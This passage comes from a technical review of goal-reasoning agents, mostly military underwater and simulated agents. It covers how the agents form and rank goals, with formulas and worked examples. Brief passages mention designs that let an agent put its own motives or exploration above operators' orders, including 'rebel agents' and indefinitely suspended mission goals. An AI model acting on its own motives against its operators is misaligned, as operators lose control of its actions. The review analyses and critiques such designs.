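The researchers then set the probability that the oracle would notice and criticize a mistake to 0, 0.2, 0.6 or 1. With less criticism, T-ARTUE took longer to reach the same level of performance, but its long-term performance did not suffer severely as long as it received some criticism. With none, it could fail to reach a high level and sometimes failed catastrophically. Powell and colleagues attribute this to an incorrect assumption early in training, which the agent could not correct by asking questions.

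T-ARTUE's questions can't correct a mistaken case, because it asks when a situation looks unfamiliar, and a mistaken case can make a situation look very familiar. An agent that treats a rescue as still under way has little reason to ask whether it is over. Only an outside observer who objects without being asked can correct the mistake.

A rough calculation shows why even a little criticism makes such a difference. If the agent makes the same mistake once in every trial, an oracle that notices it with probability 0.2 will catch it after five trials on average. The chance of missing it in all 30 trials is

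$$0.8^{30} \approx 0.001.$$

If the probability of criticism is 0, the mistake is permanent. This oracle overlooks mistakes at random, but people tend to overlook the same kinds of mistake repeatedly. An officer who thinks an agent is right to wait beside a rescued ship will never criticize it for waiting, however alert the officer is to other mistakes. Powell and colleagues concluded that good performance could be guaranteed only with a highly attentive expert.

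The 90% figure is an average, so T-ARTUE could have done slightly worse than ARTUE in every trial, or matched it in most and abandoned the voyage in a few. A commander would tolerate slightly worse results much more readily than a few abandoned voyages.

In their 2013 survey, *Breadth of Approaches to Goal Reasoning*, Vattam, Klenk and colleagues describe two agents that relied less on conversation to learn their goals. EISBot learned to play the strategy game StarCraft from recordings of human players, and GDA-C learned by trial and error which goals earned the most reward. Vattam and colleagues say a human still guided GDA-C's choice of goals indirectly, because someone had to write its reward function for each domain. They also point out that neither T-ARTUE nor EISBot considers its own needs, such as keeping enough fuel, alongside the goals it gets from people. M-ARTUE was an attempt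 to consider both.

### M-ARTUE's three motives

Wilson, Molineaux and Aha (2013), in *Domain-Independent Heuristics for Goal Formulation*, presented an agent that needs neither principles nor an expert to question. M-ARTUE differs from ARTUE only in how it forms goals. It judges each candidate goal by three motives:

- The social motive favors goals that come from the agent's human operators or teammates.
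- The opportunity motive favors gathering and saving resources, and keeping many actions available for later.
- The exploration motive favors visiting states that the agent has not visited before.

Two functions describe each motive $m$. The urgency $u_m(s_c)$ measures how much the motive matters in the current state $s_c$. The fitness $f_m(X_g)$ measures how well a plan for goal $g$ would satisfy the motive, where $X_g$ is the sequence of states that the agent expects to pass through while it carries out the plan. M-ARTUE chooses the goal with the highest sum of fitness scores, weighted by urgency:

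$$F(g) = \sum_{m} u_m(s_c)\, f_m(X_g).$$

The designers gave each motive's functions different properties:

| Motive | Urgency | Fitness of a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Social | rises as time passes without the agent achieving any operator goal | high if the plan achieves an operator goal, low otherwise |
| Opportunity | rises as resources run down and fewer actions are available | higher if the plan leaves more resources and more available actions |
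| Exploration | starts high and falls with time | higher if the plan passes through more new states |

These functions rely on the model that the planner already has and don't refer to ships, storms or submarines, so a designer can move the agent to a new domain without writing new goal rules. MADBot, an earlier agent in the survey by Vattam and colleagues, had motives tied to its domain. It drove a simulated rover and formed a goal to recharge when its battery fell below half. M-ARTUE has no such threshold and can weigh a low battery against everything else.

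The social motive is where the mission enters the calculation. A mission goal counts for more than other goals because an operator assigned it, which ARTUE's intensities couldn't express. But it is one term in a sum, and the other two can outweigh it. Take a rover with orders to drive to a destination, which could survey an unvisited valley instead. With illustrative numbers:

| | Social | Opportunity | Exploration |
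|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness of driving to the destination | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fitness of surveying the valley | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Urgency early in the run | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Urgency later in the run | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Early in the run, the destination scores 0.59 and the valley 0.96, so the rover explores. Later the scores are 1.01 and 0.42, and it follows its orders. In general, with these fitness scores, the mission wins when

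$$u_{\text{social}} > 0.1\,u_{\text{opportunity}} + 0.6\,u_{\text{exploration}}.$$

M-ARTUE improves on fixed intensities in one respect. Neglect makes its social motive more urgent, while exploring becomes less appealing. If the urgency can rise far enough, the agent will eventually turn to its orders without a special rule.

The agent may still act on an order at the wrong time, because the social urgency depends on how long the agent has gone without achieving an operator's goal, not on how soon the operator needs the result. An urgent order at the start of a run arrives when the agent is most inclined to look around. The social motive also counts achieving any operator goal as progress, so an agent with one easy order and one hard one could satisfy it for a while by doing the easy one, even if the hard one mattered far more to the operator.

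General motives save designers the trouble of listing situations, but they leave out obligations that apply only in particular ones. ARTUE rescued the crew of a sinking ship because an expert had written a principle about rescue. M-ARTUE's social motive gives it no reason to help strangers in distress unless somebody orders it to, because they are neither operators nor teammates. It might still approach the wreck to explore a place it had never visited.

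Before choosing a goal, M-ARTUE estimates the consequences of each candidate by making a plan for it and scoring the states the plan would pass through. This partly addresses McKenney and Ruml's complaint that ARTUE ranks goals without knowing what achieving them will require. Shivashankar and colleagues welcomed letting the planner evaluate candidate goals, but pointed out that M-ARTUE doesn't check whether achieving one goal will make another impossible. For example, a rover might score a trip into a crater highly for its new terrain, then reach the bottom without enough power to drive to its destination. The opportunity motive would count the lost power against the trip, but only as a general loss of resources, whether or not the mission needed that power.

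### A test on simulated Mars rovers

The researchers tested M-ARTUE in a simulated Mars landscape with hazards, rather than in the Navy simulator. The agent had to bring up to three rovers to given destinations within a fixed number of actions. The three difficulty levels differed in how common the hazards were. M-ARTUE performed about as well as ARTUE, even though it had no hand-written rules for selecting goals in that domain.

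In one way, this tests subordination better than ARTUE's Scouting scenario, because the agent's objective was simply to reach the destinations in its orders. It had no separate reward for another achievement, such as sinking a submarine. If M-ARTUE had gone off to explore or hoarded its power, it would have run out of actions and done worse. Its result suggests that the other two motives did not draw it away from its orders much more than ARTUE's principles did.

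The limit on actions also made the task fairly favorable to this design. Saving power and keeping options open are useful on almost any journey through dangerous ground, so the opportunity motive and the mission mostly favored the same actions. A harder test would place plentiful resources or unexplored terrain away from the destination and give the agent just enough time to reach it. The comparison between complete agents also can't show how much each motive contributed, or how much the result depended on the relative size of the urgencies. Even a designer who doesn't assign fixed values to goals, such as 5 for the mission and 8 for the submarine, has to decide how fast the social urgency grows compared with the others.

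NRL researchers later proposed adding a motive for earning the operator's trust. *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Wilson and Aha, 2021) describes their newer agent, which doesn't extend its knowledge of goals while underwater because it has no contact with an operator there. T-ARTUE's method needs an expert within reach. The newer agent also has no built-in motive to explore, but operators who want exploration can reward it through a mission task such as a seafloor survey. Wilson and Aha also observe that T-ARTUE and M-ARTUE each select a single goal in response to a discrepancy and do not plan a series of goals.

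### Motives that are meant to hold an agent back

Ursula Addison of the City University of New York designed *La VIDA* for an agent that still works but has lost both its assigned goals and its contact with the people who assigned them. Its motives are supposed to "both constrain and motivate agent behavior" (Addison, 2025). The example is Alfred, a household robot that loses its family during a sea voyage and ends up on an unknown island with a full battery but no vacuuming to do.

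Addison's workshop paper, also titled *la VIDA*, describes how Alfred decides what to do. Alfred's identity profile contains its roles, beliefs, five personality traits and ten values taken from a psychological theory of human values. Each value has a strength from −1 to 1. Alfred scores 1 for achievement, 0.75 for conformity, 0 for power and −1 for hedonism. Its role as a housekeeper gives it a drive to maintain order. Every possible goal has a similar set of numbers, along with its difficulty, urgency and utility, which measures how much good the goal does for the agent and its surroundings. Alfred looks for useful goals that fit its profile.

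M-ARTUE's motives mostly describe what is useful to an agent in any environment, while La VIDA's values describe what kind of agent it should be. These values can count against a goal as well as for it, so an agent with a value of −1 for hedonism should rank a purely pleasant goal low even if nothing else needs doing. Addison contrasts La VIDA with "rebel agents", an earlier design by Alexandra Coman and Héctor Muñoz-Avila that put agreement with the agents' own motives above everything else. La VIDA tries to balance that agreement against usefulness.

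In the version that Addison built, Alfred's values affect only how its goals are ranked. A goal that conflicts with them moves down the list but stays on it, and a high enough utility could presumably move it back up. The only filter that removes goals checks whether they are possible, so that Alfred doesn't try to cook without food. When two drives conflict, the stronger one prevails. Like ARTUE, Alfred can't invent new kinds of goals. It chooses from a library that Addison wrote by hand, which restricts it more strictly than its values do.

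The constraint can also change, because Addison intends the motives to adjust gradually to the agent's experience. Alfred records how each kind of goal has turned out, including its successes, failures and frustration, and uses the record when it ranks goals again. This adjustment makes sense for a robot that has to adapt to an island, but it weakens the motives as a safeguard. An operator who approved the initial profile would have to check it again later, which no operator can do in Alfred's situation.

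Addison compared two versions of the agent in 100 runs of up to seven goals each. The version with motives achieved goals with a higher average total utility than the version without. But the two versions worked in different worlds with different goals. The agent without motives was in the family home and was assigned the goals of cleaning, maintaining itself and recharging. The agent with motives was on the island and could also cook, farm and explore.

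A longer list of goals gives an agent an advantage even if its motives contribute nothing. Utilities run from 0 to 20. According to the journal article, Addison generated the goals' numerical values at random and then reused them. If every utility were equally likely, the best of three goals would be worth about 15 on average and the best of six about 17. Addison calls the results "far from conclusive" and suggests repeating the experiment with many random sets of values.

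Even a fair comparison of utility would not test whether Alfred's motives constrain its choice of goals. On the island, Alfred has no orders to disobey and nobody to inconvenience, and the score doesn't penalize a goal that conflicts with its values. To test the constraint, Addison would have to offer Alfred a useful goal that its profile should rule out. She would also have to give it a mission and a conflicting personal demand, such as a call from family, to see whether its motives keep it loyal to the mission.

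## A mine-clearance agent that asks whether a surprise threatens its mission

ARTUE, T-ARTUE and M-ARTUE choose goals in different ways, but none of them first checks whether a surprise endangers its existing goals. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues criticized earlier GDA agents for this in *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation* (2019). ARTUE explains every discrepancy and then uses its principles to decide which ones deserve a response, but it has "no formal basis" for telling a problem from a harmless surprise. The critics included Matthew Molineaux, lead author on the first ARTUE paper, and Michael Cox, who had built INTRO.

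Their everyday example is a student whose roommate unexpectedly plays loud music. The music is a problem if the student is studying for an exam, but not if she is doing her laundry. They call any mismatch between expectation and observation an anomaly, which is another word for a discrepancy. A problem is an anomaly that the agent has to deal with to meet its goals. The group had already drawn this distinction in a 2018 workshop paper by Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, *Toward Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*.

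Other researchers had noticed that many discrepancies don't require a new goal. Two earlier GDA agents ignored discrepancies as long as their current plan kept earning reward. This approach works in a game with a running score, but an underwater vehicle on a mission usually has no such score.

### The harbor and the agent

Before ships use a harbor in a military operation, someone has to clear it of mines. Clearing the whole harbor would take too long, so planners mark out a network of shipping lanes, called a Q-route, and clear only those. In the team's simulation, the Q-route is a single lane. An agent controls Remus, an autonomous underwater vehicle that can find and remove mines. The agent's three initial goals are to clear an area called GA1, clear a second area called GA2, and return home. Both areas lie within the Q-route, and the agent expects mines only in those two areas. The simulation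 also scatters mines along the rest of the route and in the water Remus crosses to reach it.

The team built its agents in MIDCA (the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture), which Cox developed with support from the Office of Naval Research, as he describes in *Goal-Driven Autonomy and Robust Architecture for Long-Duration Missions*. MIDCA has two levels, and each goes through six phases: perceive, interpret, evaluate, intend, plan and act. The lower level deals with the outside world, including unexpected mines. According to *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a review of such systems, the upper level inspects a record of the lower level's reasoning for violated expectations and forms goals to correct them.

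To explain what it finds, the agent uses Meta-AQUA, a program originally written to understand stories. Meta-AQUA has a library of explanation patterns, which are general accounts of how one thing causes another. The pattern for mines has three parts:

- the event to explain, which is that the vehicle detects a mine;
- the other conditions that must hold for the pattern to apply, such as the vehicle being at a certain location;
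- the supposed causes, which are that an enemy exists, that its submarine was in the supposedly clear area, and that the submarine laid mines there.

The pattern contains variables in place of particular submarines and locations. When the agent observes something unexpected, Meta-AQUA tries to match it with the event in each pattern. If the pattern's other conditions also hold, Meta-AQUA fills in the variables and adopts the supposed causes as its explanation. The agent then works backward through these causes until it reaches ones it can act on, and forms a goal to remove them.

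### When an anomaly counts as a problem

Let $s_c$ be the current state, $s_e$ the state the agent expected, $G_P$ its pending goals before the surprise, and $\Sigma$ its model of the available actions. A discrepancy $d$ is a problem if there is a pending goal $g_i \in G_P$ such that

$$s_c \models d, \qquad s_e \not\models d, \qquad \text{restricts}(g_i, d, \Sigma), \qquad \omega \xrightarrow{\;\chi\;} d, \qquad \omega \notin G_P.$$

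The first two conditions state that $d$ is true and that the agent didn't expect it. These two alone would describe an ordinary discrepancy.

The third condition is that the discrepancy restricts a goal, which means that no plan can achieve the goal without eliminating the discrepancy. A mine that only forces the vehicle to take a longer route doesn't restrict the goal of reaching GA2, because the vehicle can still get there without clearing the mine.

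Under the last two conditions, the agent must have an explanation $\chi$ that traces the discrepancy to a root cause $\omega$, and that cause must not be one of the agent's own goals. For example, if someone ordered Remus to place a mine at a certain spot, the agent shouldn't treat that mine as a problem.

ARTUE can form a goal unrelated to its existing ones, but this definition requires a connection. An agent that followed the definition exactly would form a new goal only when it could identify a pending goal that it could not otherwise achieve.

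### Two unexpected mines

Remus heads for GA1 via two waypoints outside the Q-route, location-a and location-b. After the first leg, it detects a mine at location-b. The agent expected no mine there, so this is an anomaly, and Meta-AQUA looks for an explanation. The explanation pattern doesn't apply because one of its conditions is false for a mine outside the Q-route. The agent forms no goal and continues with its plan.

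After clearing GA1, Remus heads for GA2 and finds another mine at location-e, between the two areas and inside the Q-route. This time the pattern applies. The agent identifies the root cause as

`mine-at(location-e)` and `in-qroute(location-e)`

and forms the goal of making the first of these false. It adds that goal to its list, makes a plan to remove the mine, and switches to the new plan.

| | Mine at location-b | Mine at location-e |
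|---|---|---|
| Did the agent expect it? | no | no |
| Is it on the ships' route? | no | yes |
| Does the pattern apply? | no | yes |
| New goal | none | remove the mine |
| Pending goals afterwards | the same as before | the earlier goals and the new one |

The mission goals stay on the list during the detour, so the agent can go on to GA2 once it has removed the mine.

The match also determines how the agent responds to a problem. In this example the root cause is the mine, and removing it clearly helps the ships. Elsewhere in the same paper, Kondrakunta and colleagues trace the cause back to the enemy, so the agent's goal becomes apprehending the enemy ship. That could prevent further mines, but it could also take a mine-clearing vehicle far from its work while the existing mines remain on the route. The definition covers whether a surprise threatens a goal but not whether the response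 is a sensible way to protect that goal, and Kondrakunta and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted definition of a good response exists.

### The goal that is missing from the list

The mine at location-e doesn't quite meet the formal definition. When Remus finds it, the remaining mission goals are to clear GA2 and go home, and Remus can do both while leaving the mine in place, as one of the comparison agents in the experiments does. The mine threatens the freight ships, whose safe passage is the purpose of the operation, but that purpose isn't among the agent's three goals. The agent responds correctly because its hand-written explanation pattern includes the Q-route as a condition, which supplies the missing part of the mission.

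The comparison of different kinds of expectations in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) helps explain this gap. ARTUE has "state expectations", which cover the whole predicted state, so it would react to unexpected mud even if the mud were nowhere near its path. The mine-clearance team used "informed expectations", which cause fewer false alarms because they contain only the accumulated effects of the agent's own actions so far.

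An agent can fail by checking too little. "Immediate expectations" cover only the effects of the last action and the conditions for the next one. If an agent with immediate expectations has to switch on several beacons and an opponent switches the first one off again, the agent won't notice and may finish its plan with the task undone.

The most selective kind that still guarantees success is the "regression expectation". The agent starts from its goal $g$ and works backward through its plan $a_1, \dots, a_n$, collecting whatever the remaining steps require:

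$$r_n = g, \qquad r_{i-1} = \big(r_i \setminus \text{add}(a_i)\big) \cup \text{pre}(a_i).$$

Here $\text{pre}(a_i)$ is the set of conditions that must hold before action $a_i$, and $\text{add}(a_i)$ is the set of facts the action makes true. If every condition in $r_{i-1}$ holds, the agent can carry out the rest of the plan and reach the goal. According to Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, of the kinds that guarantee success, only this one never flags a discrepancy irrelevant to the plan.

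Suppose the goal is for a freight ship to reach port along the Q-route, and each leg of its voyage requires the next location to be clear. Working backward from the goal gives a list of conditions that includes `clear(location-e)` but not `clear(location-b)`, because the ship never goes to location-b. The agent would respond to the mine at location-e without needing a special pattern. If the goal is only for Remus to clear GA2, and Remus can pass a mine safely, neither condition is on the list and the agent would ignore both mines.

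An agent can work out which surprises matter from its goal and its plan, but only if the goal includes what people care about. The method also needs a complete plan and an explicit goal. An HTN planner doesn't always have an explicit goal, because its input may be a task with no stated result. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that deciding when a discrepancy needs no new goal is an open problem, and they cite the 2018 workshop paper on it.

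An incompletely specified mission can also make the filter too strict. The mine at location-b lies on Remus's path from home. If it could damage the vehicle, it would threaten the goal of returning, but the pattern would still not apply because it covers only the Q-route. The agent also would not help a fishing boat that strayed near the mine.

### An experiment that penalized distraction

Kondrakunta and colleagues compared their agent with an eager agent that tried to deal with every anomaly and a baseline agent that ignored anomalies and pursued only its original goals. Each agent's score was the number of ships, out of six, that crossed the Q-route safely. The researchers tested low, medium and high densities of mines, and gave each agent a head start over the ships of 0 to 2 seconds of simulated time. They averaged ten runs for each scenario.

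With no head start, few ships survived whichever agent was at work. After half a second, the agents had made different uses of their time:

- the baseline agent had cleared GA1 and was on its way to GA2;
- the GDA agent had cleared GA1 and some of the unexpected mines on the route;
- the eager agent had cleared GA1 and mines outside the route, which no ship would have met.

The GDA agent's average lead over the eager agent across all densities was small, because at low density there were few irrelevant mines to waste time on. At medium and high density, it led by two ships out of six. Extra time beyond 1.5 seconds made no difference, since every agent had finished everything it intended to do. The eager agent should also have cleared the route by then, so the filter's advantage depends on the deadline.

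This is a better test of subordination than ARTUE's scenarios, because responding to a surprise could waste time, and the eager agent lost ships that way. The score also measured only how well the agent achieved the mission's purpose. But the surprises were all of one kind, and the agent could identify the relevant ones by checking whether they were inside a strip of water. The researchers note that each scenario had only one type of problem.

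They repeated the comparison in a simulated workplace, where the agent runs an institution and tries to raise its reputation by introducing policies. Employees sometimes object, with a strength between 1 and 100, and the agent can spend part of its budget to settle the dispute. The GDA agent settled only disputes of strength 35 or more. Its reputation was slightly lower than the eager agent's between the 50th and 120th policies. But the eager agent ran out of money at about the 140th policy, and its reputation then fell while the GDA agent's continued to rise.

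The simulation's rules favored the filter. Ignoring a dispute of strength 34 lowers reputation by 0.34 points, one of strength 35 by 0.70, and one of strength 100 by 15. The penalty doubles exactly at the agent's threshold, so its designers had given it the right boundary between an anomaly and a problem. The experiment shows that such a boundary is useful when money is short, but it does not show that an agent could find the boundary itself.

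### Four explanations for one mine

The 2019 agent had at most one explanation for each problem, by assumption. Gogineni, Kondrakunta and colleagues (2020), in *Case-Based Explanations and Goal Specific Resource Estimations*, dropped this assumption in a more complicated version of the harbor, with fishing vessels, a possible enemy in disguise and an alternative Q-route. Their agent, GATAR, has seven explanation patterns. Four of them can account for a single mine in an area that should be clear:

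| Explanation | Goals it can produce |
|---|---|
| A fishing vessel laid the mine | apprehend the vessel, clear the area, or reroute the ships |
| The vehicle's sensor has failed | recalibrate or replace the sensor, or send another vehicle |
| The tide carried the mine from GA1 or GA2 | clear the area |
| The object only looks like a mine | recalibrate or replace the sensor, or send another vehicle |

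If the tide moved the mine but the agent blames a fishing vessel, the agent may set off to apprehend an innocent crew. The threat to the mission is real in both cases, so a filter that tests only for a threat would not catch the error. GATAR uses Bayesian inference to estimate the probability of each explanation. This makes such mistakes less likely, but it doesn't help if the true cause has no pattern.

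Once GATAR has an explanation, it adds the resulting goals to its list and chooses among them. It first sets aside any goal that would need more resources than it has left. It then picks the remaining goal with the highest priority, breaking ties in favor of the one that needs the fewest resources. People set the priorities and wrote the formulas for estimating resources. Goals that concern the ships' route get a higher priority than goals elsewhere, so relevance to the mission affects how GATAR ranks goals as well as whether it forms them.

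Unlike ARTUE's fixed intensities, this order takes some account of how long each goal takes, but priority always comes first. With 100 minutes left, GATAR would choose a priority 6 goal that takes 95 minutes over any number of priority 5 goals that take ten minutes each. If the assigned areas had the lower priority, a single detour could use up nearly all the time left for them.

Gogineni and colleagues ran GATAR in ten scenarios with ten ships each. They compared it with an agent that ignored discrepancies and with one that formed the same kinds of goals but chose among them at random. With no head start, about 17% of the ships got through under every agent. As the head start grew to 150 seconds, GATAR cleared more of the route or moved the ships to the other one, and it did better than the other two agents.

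The random agent's results show that an agent can recognize a real problem and still respond in a way that hurts its mission. With a head start of 50 seconds, it did slightly worse than with none because in some scenarios it went after the enemy before clearing GA1. Its performance dropped again when the head start rose from 150 to 200 seconds, because it spent the extra time on goals such as apprehending the enemy. These goals were relevant to the mission, since each was a response to an unexpected mine and an enemy that lays mines endangers the ships, but they still drew the agent away from it.

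A goal that the agent generates for itself can also stop being useful before the agent achieves it. Kondrakunta and colleagues give the example of a Q-route that moves while the agent is clearing it, which would make the remaining mines on the old route irrelevant because ships would no longer use it. They propose monitors that check whether a goal is still worth pursuing.

### From mines to fish, and still in simulation

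The team's next agent did check directly which goals a surprise affected. In *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies*, Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues (2021) simulated a survey of Gray's Reef, a marine sanctuary off the coast of Georgia. An underwater vehicle has to search 25 grid cells for places where tagged fish gather. Currents can push it off course, barriers can block it, and remoras, fish that attach to larger animals and vessels, can halve its speed.

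When something goes wrong, the agent forms a new goal that deals with the anomaly and picks an alternative from its existing goals. It then estimates which goals the anomaly affects, and pursues the new goal only if the anomaly also affects the alternative. If a barrier blocks one cell, the agent can still reach the others, so it surveys one of them instead. A remora attached to the vehicle slows it wherever it goes, so the agent pursues the new goal of shaking the remora off, which it can do by gliding backward.

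This rule subordinates new goals more directly than the mine-clearance filter, because assigned work takes precedence whenever the agent can still do some of it. The agent using it also outscored one that always switched to another survey goal and one that always formed a new goal. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported gathering places that were real with the share of real ones that the agent found. In tests with remoras and currents, the new agent scored 0.91, against 0.76 and 0.77 for the others. When barriers were added, the scores were 0.87, 0.70 and 0.77.

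Even a threat to every remaining goal may not be worth responding to. The researchers point out that near the end of a mission, a slow vehicle might find one more gathering place in the time it would take to remove a remora.

A later version partly reversed this order of precedence. *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox, 2022) ranks goals by type when an agent has to choose between selecting another goal and changing its current one. Goals that respond to a crisis come first, then those that preserve the agent or its resources, then those that someone assigned. If the agent has enough resources, it also gives priority to forming a new goal when an anomaly badly affects its goals or health, or recurs often. It treats any anomaly it has never met as high-risk. The 2019 agent did nothing about a surprise it couldn't explain, so it could fail to respond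 to a new danger. The 2022 agent is more cautious, but a harmless novelty can interrupt its mission.

All of these results come from simulations. In 2021 the team wrote that it had "yet to deploy platforms with GDA in field trials", although it regularly sent underwater vehicles to Gray's Reef with lower-level control software. Field evaluation was one of the three main tasks in a US National Science Foundation grant whose budget period ended in January 2022. The November 2022 paper still used a simulator, and the team does not appear to have published a field trial of GDA since. The Naval Research Laboratory, by contrast, has tested a goal-reasoning agent on an underwater vehicle at sea.

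## Underwater vehicles that choose goals within a mission budget

In *Towards Applying Goal Autonomy for Vehicle Control* (2013), Wilson, Auslander and colleagues announced the laboratory's plan to put a goal-reasoning agent on a real vehicle. At the time, autonomous underwater vehicles usually worked for at most eight to sixteen hours in a small area. The researchers wanted missions that could eventually last weeks or months with very little operator contact.

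In their example, a vehicle is measuring the saltiness of the water when a surface vessel arrives and stops overhead. Steering software can prevent a collision, but the right response depends on whose vessel it is and where they meet. If the vessel is friendly, the vehicle might surface and ask it to move. A military vehicle in unfriendly waters might stop and go silent, and one in open waters might abandon its measurements and notify its operator.

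The new agent is based on ARTUE and divides the work between two programs. The goal reasoner chooses what the vehicle should do, and an existing program called IvP Helm picks the heading, speed and depth while avoiding obstacles. The goal reasoner influences the steering only by switching the helm's behaviors on and off and setting their parameters.

Other researchers had given a robot a planner called SapaReplan, which can pursue optional goals for a while but must not let them interfere with its required goals. In their proposal, Wilson, Auslander and colleagues contrasted this with GDA, which "permits the indefinite suspension of goals." The proposed vehicle could therefore postpone its survey forever if other goals always ranked higher.

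### Expectations with room for error

ARTUE's strict test for discrepancies would have caused constant false alarms at sea, because a real vehicle never arrives at exactly the predicted spot. Currents push it around, its sensors are noisy, and their readings may come slightly earlier or later than planned.

The laboratory's answer in 2014 was "bounded expectations". A new HTN planner, PHOBOS, predicts a range of acceptable values for each numerical quantity after each action. If the range for a quantity $v$ is $[l, u]$, the agent detects a discrepancy only when

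$$v < l \quad \text{or} \quad v > u.$$

Suppose a vehicle travels at 1.5 meters per second for 200 seconds, which would take it 300 meters in still water. If the current may add or subtract up to 0.1 meters per second, the planner can accept any distance from 280 to 320 meters. The vehicle continues if it has covered 290 meters, but if it has covered only 250, its software searches for an explanation.

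A narrow range makes the agent reconsider its mission needlessly, while a wide one could hide a failing motor. *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, 2014) discusses a similar choice for a vehicle that drifts off its preferred path but is still inside a boundary it must not cross. The agent can change its plan, postpone the goal, adopt another goal, or widen its expectations, in which case it will ignore any later drift within the new range. The paper also distinguishes constraints that come with a goal, for instance from an operator, from those that the agent adds itself. This distinction matters because an agent that can relax its own expectations should not be able to relax the operator's boundary in the same way.

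Ranges don't help when the position report itself is wrong. During tests of GDA on an underwater vehicle, the low-level control software once failed to determine how the vehicle was moving. The vehicle strayed well off its route, and the goal reasoner received no report of the deviation.

### Six trials in the Chesapeake Bay

Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018) reported the first in-water tests in *Goal Reasoning for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*. Roberts, Borrajo and colleagues (2018), who edited the journal issue, wrote in *Special Issue on Goal Reasoning* that they knew of no earlier example of this approach running on an underwater vehicle.

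The vehicle was an Iver2, which weighs 19 kilograms and has a top speed of about two meters per second. The agent ran on a single-core processor on board. According to Aha, who describes the tests in detail, the vehicle had three mission goals:

- reach a starting point;
- survey a region from there, moving back and forth as it would when looking for mines;
- return to the place where it was launched.

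During the survey, the agent received signs of an unexpected surface vessel. The test used a real underwater vehicle in real water, but the researchers simulated the surface vessel and its sounds. The vessel always made engine noise. In the hostile version, it also sent sonar pings, which meant it was hunting the underwater vehicle.

The agent treated both sounds as discrepancies. When it detected only engine noise, it concluded that a vessel was in range and formed no new goal. When it detected pings, it concluded that a hostile vessel was in range and formed the goal of reaching a designated safe point. As in ARTUE, rules written in advance set the priorities, and this goal outranked the survey. The vehicle went to the safe point and circled there until the pinging stopped. The agent then inferred that the hostile vessel had gone and resumed the survey.

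The agent responded correctly in all 25 simulator trials and in all six trials in the Chesapeake Bay, three with a hostile vessel and three with a neutral one. In the neutral trials, the agent had to notice the engine noise, explain it and continue the survey. These trials usefully extend ARTUE's earlier scenarios, where responding to a surprise was nearly always right. The test was still easy, because the rules already linked pings to retreat and gave the agent no other response to consider.

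There were also only six trials, and an agent that failed one trial in three would still pass six in a row about 9% of the time. The water was calm and the mission short, so the agent didn't have to cope with sensor drift or low power. The tests are good evidence that the software can run on a small vehicle's computer and direct a real vehicle. They are weaker evidence about the agent's judgment, because the hostile vessel always left in time for the vehicle to finish its survey. Aha describes no limit on the wait, so if the vessel had stayed, the vehicle might have circled until its battery ran down.

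Aha wanted to try M-ARTUE's general motives on the vehicle next, and to add a path planner that could estimate the time and energy each plan would take.

### A detour that uses up the survey's power

Wilson and Aha took up the second of these plans in 2021, after criticizing their own earlier agent for selecting goals without accurate estimates of the resources its plans would use. They also called its strategy "reactive and myopic", because it picked the next goal without considering the effect on the rest of the mission. In their example, before a vehicle takes a closer look at a passing vessel, it needs to know whether it will still have enough power to finish its survey.

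Suppose the vehicle has 100 units of power left. The rest of the survey will take 70 and the trip home 20, which leaves 10 to spare. Going to inspect the vessel and coming back to the survey would take 15.

An agent like the one in the 2018 tests might have a rule that ranks the inspection above the survey. Its planner finds a plan that takes 15 units of power, which seems feasible with 100 available. The agent inspects the vessel and returns to the survey with 85 units. After setting aside 20 for the trip home, it has 65 for a survey that needs 70, so part of the region goes unsearched. The agent doesn't encounter a discrepancy until power runs short, when it can no longer recover what it used on the inspection.

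The agent also misses a better option. If the vessel stays where it is and is close to the route home, inspecting it on the way back might add only five units. The survey, the inspection and the trip home would then take 95 units in total, and the vehicle could do everything. An agent that compares goals one at a time can't find this plan, because the saving depends on the order in which the vehicle pursues them.

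### Tasks, routes and budgets

Wilson and Aha's new agent therefore chooses a whole sequence of goals. Each goal corresponds to one task, such as surveying a region, from a library that people wrote beforehand. The agent no longer plans individual actions because each task activates ready-made steering behaviors.

Every task $T$ has a reward $r(T)$ and a list of costs. Time is the main cost, and risk can be another. The costs depend on when the vehicle does the task. For example, surveying a region is risky if the agent predicts that another vessel will cross it during the survey, but the same survey may be safe an hour later.

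To estimate the time and risk of traveling between tasks, the agent scatters points at random over the area and connects nearby points that have a clear path between them. It assigns each connection a time and a risk, and updates both as its beliefs change. A connection takes longer against the current and is riskier while a vessel is near it. A standard search method, A*, then finds the best route between two tasks, using the operator's weights for time and risk.

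The remaining problem is to decide which tasks to do and in what order. Mathematicians call this the orienteering problem, after the sport in which runners find their own way between checkpoints. Let $T_0$ be the vehicle's present state and $T_{n+1}$ the end of the mission. The agent looks for the sequence of tasks $T_1, \dots, T_n$ that achieves

$$\max \sum_{k=1}^{n} r(T_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{n+1} c_i(T_{k-1}, T_k, t_k) < B_i \ \text{ for every cost } i.$$

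Here $c_i(T_{k-1}, T_k, t_k)$ is the cost of going from task $T_{k-1}$ to task $T_k$ and completing $T_k$, starting at time $t_k$, and $B_i$ is the operator's budget for that kind of cost. The agent may leave tasks out, and must do so when it doesn't have time for all of them.

Other researchers have used the same formulation underwater. *Towards Real-Time Search Planning in Subsea Environments* (2017) uses it to choose which rows of a search area to survey, with the expected reduction in risk as the reward. In *Hierarchical Multi-Modal Planning for Fixed-Altitude Sparse Target Search and Sampling* (2026), the planner converts the remaining mission time into a distance, solves the problem, sends the vehicle to the first target only, and then solves the problem again.

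### Three goals in 100 minutes

Suppose that a vehicle has 100 minutes to complete its work and return to its starting point. It can survey region A, survey region B and inspect a stationary vessel:

| Task | Reward | Time for the task | Travel from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey region A | 50 | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Survey region B | 30 | 25 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Inspect the vessel | 25 | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |

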